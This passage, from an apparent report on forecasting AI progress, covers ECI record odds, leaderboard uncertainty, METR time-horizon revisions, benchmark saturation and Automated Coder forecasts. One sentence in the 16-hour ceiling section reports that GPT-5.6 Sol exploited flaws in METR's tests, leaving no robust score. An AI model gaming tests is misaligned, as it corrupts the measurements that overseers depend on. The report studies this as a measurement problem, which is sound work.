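where c is the improvement per release and Y_n is random scatter. They showed that the chance of a record settles at a constant level instead of falling towards zero. For most kinds of scatter this level is hard to calculate, but there is a simple answer for the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the best of many attempts. Its formula is

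P(Y ≤ y) = exp(−e^(−y/β)),

where β sets the width. The chance that release k scores at most x is then

exp(−e^(−(x − ck)/β)) = exp(−w_k · e^(−x/β)), with w_k = e^(ck/β).

The best of w driftless draws has exactly this distribution, so release k behaves like a bundle of w_k lottery tickets, each equally likely to win. The chance that release n is the best so far is its share of the tickets:

P_n = w_n / (w_1 + … + w_n) = (1 − e^(−c/β)) / (1 − e^(−cn/β)).

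As n grows, the denominator approaches 1, which leaves

P = 1 − e^(−c/β).

If c is zero, every release has one ticket, so the chance is again 1/n. By the same lottery argument, Yang's model and the improving-competitor model give the same record chances when a = e^(c/β).

For the ECI, with one strong release a month and a trend of 14 points a year, c is 1.17 points. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the simulation, β is 1.56, because a Gumbel distribution has a standard deviation of 1.28β. The chance that a strong release sets a record is then 1 − e^(−0.75), or 53%. That means a record every 58 days on average, close to the 53 days between actual ECI records.

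Doubling the number of strong releases to two a month lowers each one's chance of setting a record to 31%, because the models improve less from one to the next. The expected number of records a month rises only from 0.53 to 0.62. It cannot exceed the monthly improvement divided by β, which is 0.75, however many models companies release.

The 53% averages over all the scores the current record might have. A forecaster who knows the record can make a better estimate, because the next release is less likely to beat the record after an outlier like o1, which raised it by six points, than after a release that barely raised it. The simulation therefore starts from the actual score of 166.

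Temperature records follow the same model. According to *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (2010), a normal distribution with a linear trend reproduces the number of record-breaking temperatures at European and American weather stations. *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* (2012) uses the same model and concentrates on the case in which the trend per step is much smaller than the scatter. Records then behave for a long time almost as if there were no trend. With c/β at 0.02, the Gumbel formula gives a 4.4% chance of a record in year 30, compared with 3.3% without a trend. With the ECI's c/β of 0.75, the chance comes within about a percentage point of its final level after five releases.

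### Ranking a year that is not over

During the year, the US climate agency NOAA publishes the odds that the current year will be the warmest on record. A year's temperature is an average, so each finished month fixes part of the result. The forecaster fills in the missing months many times with plausible temperatures, based on how such months have varied in the past, and counts how often the full-year average beats the record.

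Suppose the record year was 1.20 °C above the baseline and the first nine months of this year averaged 1.24 °C. This year sets a record if the last three months average more than 1.08 °C. If the forecaster expects them to average 1.18 °C, with a standard error of 0.12 °C, the chance of a record is 80%. If the average is still 1.24 °C after 11 months, December has to exceed 0.76 °C, and the chance is above 99%.

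The same method can rank years by AI progress. The ECI record rose by 12.4 points in 2025, from o1's 142.67 to GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.07. By 1 October 2026 it had risen by another 10.9, to 166. In the simulation, the record has a 72% chance of passing 167.5 by 31 December, which would make the gain for 2026 larger than the gain for 2025.

These odds settle later in the year than the odds for temperature. December makes up only a twelfth of the annual average temperature, so it can rarely change a year's ranking, but a single model released on 30 December can add four points to the AI record. However, a bad release can't lower an AI record, while a cold December can drop a year out of first place.

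A more serious difference from monthly temperatures is that AI companies decide when to release a model, whether to release it at all, and how many versions to offer. If a company holds back disappointing models, records will be more common per release than per attempt. Companies may also time their releases around each other, whereas the formulas above treat releases as independent. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both came out on 5 February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models came out 23 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the record.

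### Who set the ECI records

Of the 13 records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, OpenAI set ten, Google two and Anthropic one. The table shows the 12 that followed o1-mini. The table's last column includes models released on the same day as the new record-holder.

| Record-holder | Developer | Gain over the previous record (points) | Days since the previous record | Other releases since then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
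| o1 | OpenAI | 6.03 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 1.96 | 104 | 12 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 2.43 | 16 | 7 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 0.45 | 55 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 2.49 | 58 | 11 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 0.29 | 61 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 2.77 | 42 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 2.01 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 1.15 | 56 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 2.33 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 3.16 | 49 | 13 |
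| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.77 | 47 | 10 |

The gains average 2.2 points, but the largest is 21 times the smallest. Part of this variation comes from which versions of their models companies release. Five of OpenAI's records belong to "pro" versions, which use more computation on each answer. If OpenAI had never released them, there would have been 11 records instead of 13, and Claude Fable 5 would have gained 3.8 points over the standard GPT-5.5 instead of 0.8 over GPT-5.5 Pro. A small gain can therefore reflect a rival's earlier release of its most expensive version rather than slow progress.

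About one release in ten set a record, but that average is of little use for any particular release.

| Developer | Releases | Records | Share of releases that set a record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 29 | 10 | 34% |
| Google | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 14 | 1 | 7% |
| All others | 59 | 0 | 0% |

Many of the releases were never candidates to set a record. When o1-mini held the record at 137, the index gained small open models such as INTELLECT-1, which scored 100. A forecaster should therefore count only serious attempts. Of the 20 models that came out between Fable 5 and mid-August 2026 without setting a record, only GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came within two points of it. A strong release has about an even chance of setting a record, so two misses are unremarkable. Counting all 20 releases, at one record per ten, would put the chance of no record at 12%, which might look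 like weak evidence of a slowdown.

Leads have become short. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and a model typically stays on top for about seven weeks. Companies keep the lead longer than individual models do. Of the 12 changes in the table above, seven were from one OpenAI model to another and only five were between companies.

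An older line of research tried to predict the size of the next improvement. In *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023), Ege Erdil and Jaime Sevilla found that improvements to world records in speedrunning, where players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, followed a power law. Their method forecast later records better than assuming no change, both in speedrunning and on machine-learning benchmarks. They concluded that a sudden large improvement in machine learning was unlikely but possible.

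The ECI gains do not shrink steadily the way one would expect speedrunning gains to shrink near the fastest possible time. The first six gains in the table average 2.3 points and the last six average 2.0, and without o1's jump the early average would be 1.5. A forecaster can therefore sample the next gain from the past ones, with a small chance of another jump as large as o1's, though that chance is hard to estimate from one example in 12.

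### Is the leader really ahead?

A published record is a measurement, and the best-scoring model may not be the most capable one. In September, Claude Fable 5 had 162.48 points, with a 90% interval from 159.33 to 165.76, and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.71, with an interval from 158.95 to 164.88. A 90% interval is about 3.29 standard errors wide, so the standard errors are 1.95 and 1.80. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that Fable 5 is truly ahead is

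Φ((162.48 − 161.71) / √(1.95² + 1.80²)) = Φ(0.29) = 61%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is only slightly better than a coin toss.

With more rivals, the leader's position becomes less certain. Claude Opus 5 had 161.59 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 161.06, with similar intervals. Under the same assumptions, Fable 5 has a 42% chance of being the best of the four. It is still the most likely candidate, but one of the others is probably better.

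Taking the highest of several noisy scores also tends to overstate the frontier. If four models were equally capable and each score had an independent error of 1.8 points, the highest would be about 1.85 points too high on average, which is almost seven weeks of progress. Epoch AI's current method does not correct for this because it initially assumes that all capability values over a very wide range are equally likely, so it does not pull extreme scores towards the rest.

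The errors are correlated, however, because Epoch AI measures every model against the same two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If noise makes the measured gap between those two models 5% too small, every model's distance from 130 comes out about 5% too large. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro would both gain about 1.7 points, while the gap between them would change by only 0.04. This error widens both intervals but cannot change which model is ahead. A correlation of 0.5 between the two models' errors would raise the chance that Fable 5 is ahead to 66%, and a correlation of 0.8 would raise it to 74%.

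A forecaster with access to the fit does not need to guess the correlation. The Bayesian method that Epoch AI adopted in November normally produces 4,000 plausible sets of values, each covering every model. The probability that one model is ahead of another is the share of sets in which it scores higher, which automatically takes shared errors into account. This probability still leaves out errors that the method does not model. Epoch AI warns that developers may report only flattering results or optimise their models for particular benchmarks, and runs its own tests partly to limit this.

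Published rankings have changed without any new release. When Fable 5 came out in June, it led GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, as ProPakistani reported. On 8 July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-4's long lead, and in the data for that analysis GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 161.29 to 161.00. By September, Fable 5 was ahead again. On the July figures, Fable 5 never held the record, and Anthropic drops off the list of record-setters.

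The ranking at the end of July also depends on when the scores were published. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol led the ECI when Opus 5 came out on 24 July, but in the September data Sol is behind both Anthropic models. A forecast that OpenAI would lead on 24 July was therefore right by the scores published then but wrong by those published five weeks later.

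### Which company will lead at the end of the year

Whether OpenAI's two-point lead over Anthropic on 1 October lasts until 31 December depends mostly on which companies release a new top model by then. Suppose each new model's score has a mean of 167 and a standard deviation of 2 points, which is about what the simulation gives for mid-November.

| New top models by 31 December | OpenAI leads | Anthropic leads |
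| --- | --- | --- |
| None, or only OpenAI's | 100% | 0% |
| Only Anthropic's | 31% | 69% |
| One from each | 55% | 45% |

If each company independently has a 70% chance of a release, Anthropic has a 37% chance of leading and OpenAI has a 63% chance. OpenAI's lead helps it even less when Google is added. If all three companies release a model with the same expected score, OpenAI's chance drops to 35% and the others have 32% each.

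Past records would suggest a much safer lead for OpenAI, which set ten of the 13 (77%) and held the top position on 83% of the days between 12 September 2024 and 1 September 2026. But in the September data, Anthropic's Fable 5 had led all summer, so the recent history is much less one-sided. A forecaster could use the long history to adjust expected scores, for instance by giving OpenAI's next model an extra half-point, and use company announcements to estimate the chances of a release.

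Traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* have also estimated how high the record will go. At one point they gave a 73% chance to a score of at least 170, with a median of about 174. These prices probably date from early in the year, since traders still gave almost 4% to scores below 160, a level GPT-5.5 Pro passed in April. The record was 166 on 1 October, so reaching 174 would take a gain of eight points in three months, more than twice the usual pace. Prices from before the summer are therefore a poor guide to the last quarter.

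The leader also depends on the index. When Opus 5 launched, Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with Opus 5 at 61, Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, while OpenAI led the ECI. The indices differed again in November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On the ECI, Fable 5.2 shared the top two places with an OpenAI model.

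## When the test changes or runs out

A forecast can be wrong even when AI models improve as the forecaster expected, because the organisation that runs the test may change it before the question resolves. In 2026 METR replaced its task suite in January, corrected its fitting method in March, and warned in May that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. The January and March changes each moved projected dates by a month or more, although the models were the same.

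### New tasks in January 2026

METR's first suite, Time Horizon 1.0, had 170 tasks. To make Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, so only 102 of the new suite's 228 tasks are identical in both versions. It also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR's announcement gives horizons on both versions for seven models:

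| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Horizon estimates fell for models with short horizons and rose for models with long ones, so the trend line became steeper. The estimate for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 9 minutes to 5. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so both versions of that trend share the same early points.

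The new software explains little of the change. METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software and got nearly the same horizons, for example 116 and 119 minutes for o3. METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random variation between runs. It had no strict rule for choosing tasks, and it thinks the new ones probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

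The flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes may explain why the GPT-4 models moved so far. If 4-minute and 8-minute tasks are almost equally hard for an AI, a small change in its success rate shifts the 50% point a long way.

The version 1.1 doubling times are within METR's intervals for version 1.0, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because those intervals describe how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two versions share many tasks. Changing the tasks moved the doubling time since 2024 by 18%, more than any of ErnestScribbler's changes to the human completion times.

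The essay *METR Time Horizons* took the revision as confirmation that horizons were doubling much faster than every seven months, but warned that METR's choice of tasks could have produced the result. The revision is poor evidence that the pace of AI progress changed, because version 1.0 gives a slower trend for the same models.

### What a linking slope does to a date

*Linking* means putting scores from two versions of a test on one scale. A forecaster takes *anchor models*, which have scores on both versions, and fits a line to the logarithms of their horizons:

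log₂(h_new) = α + β · log₂(h_old).

If the slope β is 1, every horizon changes by the same factor, and every crossing date moves by the same number of days. The horizons of the five anchor models from 2025 rose by 23% on average, or 0.3 doublings. At 109 days per doubling, that would make the forecast date of any milestone about a month earlier.

If β is not 1, the doubling time changes too. When the old horizon doubles every d days, log₂(h_old) rises by 1/d a day and log₂(h_new) by β/d, so the new doubling time is d/β. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) estimated β at 1.206 from seven models, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Dividing 109 days by 1.206 gives 90 days, close to METR's 89.

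The table shows how the slope affects a projection that starts from 5 hours on 24 November 2025, the release date of Claude Opus 4.5. For simplicity, it uses the same 5 hours for both versions.

| Linking slope β | Doubling time on the new version | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no change) | 109 days | Late May 2027 | Late June 2028 |
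| 1.021 | 107 days | Mid-May 2027 | Early June 2028 |
| 1.206 | 90 days | Late February 2027 | Mid-January 2028 |
| 1.390 | 78 days | Late December 2026 | Early October 2027 |

Costa's central estimate moves the forecast date for the working-month milestone three months earlier and the date for the working-year milestone more than five months earlier. The interval around the slope gives a range of almost five months for the first date and eight months for the second, before accounting for uncertainty about AI progress.

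The evidence that β differs from 1 is weak. Costa's estimate is 1.206, while the same calculation on the seven models in METR's January table gives 1.26. Costa froze the data in August, after METR's March correction raised the estimates for weak models and lowered those for strong ones, which probably explains the difference. Most of the excess over 1 comes from the two GPT-4 models. Without them, the five models from 2025 give a slope of 1.03, with an interval from about 0.6 to 1.5. When Costa left out one model at a time, the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275, but this test always keeps at least one GPT-4 model, so it cannot show how much the result depends on the pair.

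On 2025 models alone, the new version looks like a uniform shift, which moves dates by a month. With the GPT-4 models included, the slope has changed and the dates move by three months or more. Costa calculates that seven anchors are enough to reliably detect only a departure of about 25% from a slope of 1, and that detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 anchors.

### The March correction

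Before March, METR's fitting method penalized steep curves, which made every model's success curve a little too shallow. This moved the 50% point to longer tasks for strong models and to shorter tasks for weak ones. METR explained that removing the penalty therefore lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and raised some of the earliest. The change made the trend slightly flatter, after the January revision had made it steeper.

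A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at one doubling every 89 days. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction was large enough to reverse the answer to a question about a 14-hour horizon.

METR's March analysis compared several replacements for its success curve by testing each on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. METR had not adopted that curve by then, and its published horizons could change again if it did. Forecasters should expect more revisions of this kind.

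### The 16-hour ceiling

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if the suite has enough tasks that the model usually fails. According to Lee, the hardest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours. If a model solves many of these, METR has almost no data on the upper side of the curve, so the interval around the model's horizon becomes very wide, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved that model's first estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. If horizons double every 131 days, going from 8 to 20 hours takes nearly six months.

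METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report, weeks after the release of version 1.1, that the larger suite was already nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results page with a horizon of at least 16 hours, along with the warning about readings above 16 hours.

A reading of "at least 16 hours" is a lower bound, and a forecaster should not enter it in a trend as exactly 16. If a trend predicts a horizon of μ hours and the measurement error is s doublings, the chance of a reading of at least 16 hours is

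1 − Φ(log₂(16/μ) / s).

Suppose one trend predicted 10 hours for April 2026 and another predicted 18, with an error of 0.93 doublings, the same as for Claude Opus 4.6. The chance of a result of at least 16 hours would be 23% under the first trend and 57% under the second, so that result would favour the faster trend by about 2.5 to 1. Recording it as exactly 16 hours would reduce the ratio to 1.3 to 1. Leaving the model out would lose the evidence and, because only strong models hit the ceiling, bias the fitted trend downward.

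In June 2026, METR (2026) gave no robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had exploited flaws in the tests. The estimate ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted those attempts.

### Tests with a maximum score

A percentage test runs out when scores bunch together near its maximum. Lee's example is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. The question "When will a model reach 95% on MMLU?" therefore has no good answer, however fast AI improves. Companies have also largely stopped reporting MMLU scores, though no one has withdrawn the test.

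FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, ran out much faster. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The best score rose by 6.6 on the logit scale in 14 months. At a steady pace on that scale, it would have gone from 20% to 80% in about six months, so a forecaster would have had only about half a year of highly informative scores.

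The rise was faster than a forecast based on general progress would have suggested. The ECI frontier rose by about 18.5 points over the same period, from 147.5 to 166. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the steeper of the two in the earlier comparison with WeirdML, this would take a benchmark from 5% to 72%. Reaching 97.6% requires a slope of about 0.36. Either Tier 4 scores respond very sharply to ability, or models improved faster in mathematics than in general. Epoch AI's revision of the tier may also have contributed, since the 5% and 97.6% scores are not from exactly the same test.

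Indices that combine several tests avoid a hard maximum by replacing saturated tests, but each replacement can change every model's score. Artificial Analysis used three versions of its index within about a week of GPT-6 Astra's launch. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 and GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the first version, but both scored 53 on the third, so no formula that keeps higher scores higher can convert the first version's scores into the third's. The new index weighs different abilities, so a forecast of "60 points" on the old one has no exact equivalent.

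### Few independent measurements

If the tests keep changing, a forecaster might prefer to predict capability from something more stable, such as *training compute*, the amount of computation used to train a model. Costa checked whether public data allow this by auditing 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 43 have an estimate of training compute and 26 have a METR time horizon, but only seven have both.

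The gaps differ between closed and open-weight systems. Companies with closed models mostly do not disclose compute, so 19 of the 27 closed systems lack an estimate, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have a compute estimate, but none has a time horizon in Costa's data. METR's version change probably explains some of these missing time horizons. Costa used version 1.1, and METR's update log shows that it added several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, before that version existed. A curve through the seven remaining systems cannot separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms or data.

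The audit also found that 52 of 71 quantitative results, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon programme. These results share tasks, human times and scoring rules, so their errors are related. If n measurements each have an error variance of σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If 52 measurements have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, their average is only as precise as the average of two independent ones. Many points close to a trend line can therefore make the level of the trend look much more certain than it is. ErnestScribbler estimates that if METR's human times were all off by as much as individuals typically differ, horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time would stay the same, but at 131 days per doubling, every crossing date would move by about five months.

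### Scoring the same models on both versions

The most direct remedy is to run a set of anchor models, chosen to cover the whole range of ability, on both the old and new tests. Costa recommends this over joining the two series. Anchor models with very different scores give a more precise slope for the link between the tests than the same number of similar models, so careful selection can reduce the number needed below 31.

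Companies retire old models, which limits the number of available anchors. METR could run two of its early models on the new tasks only because it tested them on the old software before companies retired them.

The scale can also change how two tests appear to be related. Costa used six models to link MMLU to MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, and found a slope of 0.98 on the logit scale, 1.31 on raw percentages and 1.98 on logarithms. A forecaster could therefore find a nearly constant shift between the tests on the logit scale but a large change in slope on logarithms.

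A link between old and new scores is least reliable for the most capable models. The line through the seven models in METR's January table predicts a version 1.1 horizon of 7.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but METR measured 5.3 hours. The problem is worse for models above the old test's ceiling, because they have no reliable old score to compare. Any link from version 1.1 to a suite with week-long tasks has to extend a line fitted to horizons below 16 hours.

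When few models have been tested on both versions of a benchmark, the tasks that the versions share can help. METR publishes data for both versions, so a forecaster can refit the trend on the 102 unchanged tasks alone. This shows how much of a change in the doubling time comes from new tasks, though the smaller set gives a noisier estimate and reaches its ceiling just as soon.

### Falling back on a combined scale

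When one test runs out, a forecaster can use the ECI instead. The time horizon doubles roughly every five ECI points, so GPT-6 Astra, at 166, is 3.2 doublings above GPT-5, at 150. GPT-5's version 1.1 horizon of 214 minutes then implies about 33 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Naam reproduces a similar estimate by Todd, who used Anthropic's variant of the index to put the best models at 30 to 40 hours.

The estimate depends heavily on the conversion rate. At four points per doubling, the same gap gives 57 hours, and at six it gives 23. Forecasters estimated the rate from models that METR could measure, so nobody has checked whether it holds above 16 hours. Forecasting a milestone stated in ECI points doesn't require this conversion.

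The ECI also needs a supply of unsaturated tests. In item response theory, the information that a test question provides about a model's ability is proportional to

α² · p · (1 − p),

where α is the slope and p is the chance of a correct answer. The information is greatest at p = 0.5. At 97.6% it is less than a tenth as large, so a saturated benchmark hardly affects the ranking of the best models. Epoch AI has to keep adding harder benchmarks, and it has to test enough models on both old and new ones to keep the scale connected.

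A high ECI also does not show that a model can do every kind of work. Hong tested six models on office tasks, including the two at the top of the index, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### Building harder tasks

Longer tasks raise METR's ceiling, but exponential growth soon reaches the new one. Raising the ceiling from 16 to 160 hours allows 3.3 more doublings. Lee expected tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours to extend the benchmark's life by at least a couple of years, which fits a doubling time of seven months. At 89 days per doubling, they would extend it by about ten months.

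Long tasks are also expensive to time. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Three attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost at least $480,000. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs for weeks. METR can use expert estimates instead, but it found that only 80% of them fall within a factor of four of the true time.

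METR has tried several new kinds of measure. In April 2026 it published results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which AI agents completed coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rewriting a 16,000-line program (described in *研究*, a Chinese version of METR's research list). In July it proposed the *expenditure horizon*, a measure of how well an AI agent can optimise something, and illustrated it with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The expenditure horizon does not continue the time-horizon series, so it cannot be used to resolve a forecasting question stated in hours.

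The November update by Kinniment and colleagues has appendices on estimating task difficulty, on diagnostics for the time horizon and on modelling a measure that METR abbreviates as MCI. METR also added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to grade. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

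Verbal grades like these can show improvement, but they are a poor basis for forecasting a date. Two grades a year apart do not establish a rate, and no one knows how far "borderline" is from clearly good. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain hard to establish on tasks that are hard to check.

### Writing the rule before the test disappears

A resolution rule can settle in advance what counts when a test changes, though it cannot improve the measurement. Suppose that in August 2026 a forecaster is estimating whether METR will report a horizon above 40 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster gives a 70% chance that the best model's true horizon on tasks like METR's will be above 40 hours. There is a 50% chance that METR will release a suite that can measure horizons that long, a 30% chance that it will keep the old suite and its warning, and a 20% chance that it will stop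 publishing. For simplicity, the 70% is the same in all three cases.

| Rule | Chance of "yes" |
| --- | --- |
| Only readings on version 1.1 that METR considers reliable count | 0% |
| A new version counts, and without one the answer is "no" | 35% |
| A new version counts, and without one the organisers cancel the question | 70% of the questions that resolve |

The same belief about AI gives three very different forecasts depending on the question's rules, so comparing forecasts from two websites requires reading their rules first. Cancelling questions also makes the resolved ones an unfair sample, because it removes exactly the cases in which models outgrew the test.

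A rule that accepts a new version should specify how to convert the threshold. For example, the link converts a milestone of 8 hours on version 1.0 to about 14 hours on version 1.1 if it uses all seven anchor models from METR's January table, but to about 10 hours if it uses only the five models from 2025. Organisers who choose the anchors after seeing the new scores can in effect choose the answer. Keeping the threshold at 8 hours is simpler and can also be decided before the question starts, but the milestone then becomes easier or harder when the tasks change.

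METR had no reliable way to measure a horizon above 16 hours from May 2026 until it added longer tasks in November. If a model first passed 24 hours in July, METR can establish that only by running it on the newer tasks. The rule for a question about dates therefore also has to specify whether a late measurement counts, how long the organisers will wait for it, and what they will do if the company has retired the model by then.

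## From a benchmark threshold to a milestone in the world

Some forecasts are about events that aren't defined by a test score. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a milestone called the Automated Coder (AC). A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No company is likely to make that choice openly, so nobody can look up when it happened. A forecaster has to judge which measurable level of AI capability corresponds to the milestone, and that judgement can change the forecast date more than the measurements do.

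One OpenAI survey came close to measuring AC directly. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. AC would correspond to giving up all the software engineers permanently. A single survey shows no trend, so it can't be used to forecast a date.

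### How the AI Futures Model reaches a date

The group launched its current model in December 2025. The launch post, narrated by TYPE III AUDIO (2025), divides the model into three stages: automating coding, automating research taste (judging which ideas are worth pursuing), and an intelligence explosion, in which AI research done by AI speeds up further AI research. The AC date comes from the first stage.

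The model measures progress in *effective compute*, which combines the computation used to train an AI with the efficiency of the training methods. A method that reaches the same ability with half the computation doubles effective compute. In the original version, the forecaster supplies the current doubling time of METR's time horizon and the 80% horizon that AC would require. The model converts that horizon into a required amount of effective compute and simulates how fast companies will reach it, given trends in computing power, human labour and AI's contribution to research.

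AI's contribution to research progress is easy to count twice. If AI is already speeding up research, the measured trend includes that help. A model that treats the trend as purely human progress and then adds AI's help will give dates that are too early. The AI Futures Project found this flaw in its own model and corrected it in August 2026.

A programmer's job consists mostly of tasks much shorter than a year, but real tasks are less tidy than METR's and depend on knowledge of the company's code. A forecaster who thinks the gap between METR's tasks and real work is wide can require a longer benchmark horizon.

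The table shows how much this choice matters. Its figures are based on an 80% horizon of one hour on 1 January 2026. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August 2025, and doubling every four months would have brought that to about an hour by January. The figures also rely on a constant doubling time and 2,000 working hours a year.

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Every 4.5 months | Every 4 months |
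| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One working month | May 2029 | October 2028 | June 2028 |
| One working year | January 2031 | February 2030 | August 2029 |
| Three working years | October 2031 | September 2030 | March 2030 |
| Ten working years | July 2032 | May 2031 | October 2030 |

Each tenfold rise in the required horizon adds log₂ 10 = 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at a four-month doubling time and 18 months at 5.5. Raising the requirement from one month to ten years delays the date by 28 months in the fastest column, while a factor-of-two error in METR's measurement of the starting horizon would move it by only four months. More test results can improve the estimates of the starting horizon and the doubling time, but they cannot show which required horizon is right.

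### The April 2026 update

On 2 April the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for AC from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. The group gave several reasons, which are different kinds of evidence:

- It switched to version 1.1 of METR's tasks, which is a change in the test and not in the AI models.
- It added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the fast trend since 2024.
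- Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their doubling times to 4 and 4.5 months, citing further analysis of older data as well as the new tasks and results.
- Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive.

In the table, shortening Kokotajlo's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowering his requirement from three years to one moves the date from October 2031 to August 2029, or 25 months earlier. The faster doubling time accounts for 16 to 19 of those months, depending on which change comes first, and the lower requirement for the other six to nine. His actual median moved by about a year and a half, to an earlier date than the table gives, because the full model lets progress accelerate. The group did not mention a new requirement for Lifland, whose median moved at least as far, so a shift of that size was possible without a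 lower requirement.

Claude Opus 4.6 both supported the faster doubling time and persuaded Kokotajlo that a shorter horizon would be enough. Because its time horizon and its usefulness in practice are related, the combined shift in the forecast may give too much weight to a single model.

The group also compared events with *AI 2027* and estimated that the world was moving about 65% as fast as the scenario, which would put AC in 2028. It noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after release. It gave less weight to AI company researchers' predictions that automated research was near, because many other researchers expected it to take longer.

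### Criticism of the earlier models

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a critique of the forecasting models behind *AI 2027*. One of titotal's central objections was to the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Such a curve reaches an infinite horizon on a fixed date, and titotal argued that the forecast then hardly depends on how capable current AI models are.

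The objection is easy to check with the numbers above. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less, the time needed for n doublings is

40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, going from a one-hour horizon on METR's scale to a working year takes 11 doublings, or 27 months. Starting from one minute instead would add only six months, and raising the required horizon from one month to ten years would add nine or ten. With a constant doubling time, the same changes would add almost two years and 28 months, respectively. The forecast date depends mostly on the 10% figure, which the data do not determine precisely.

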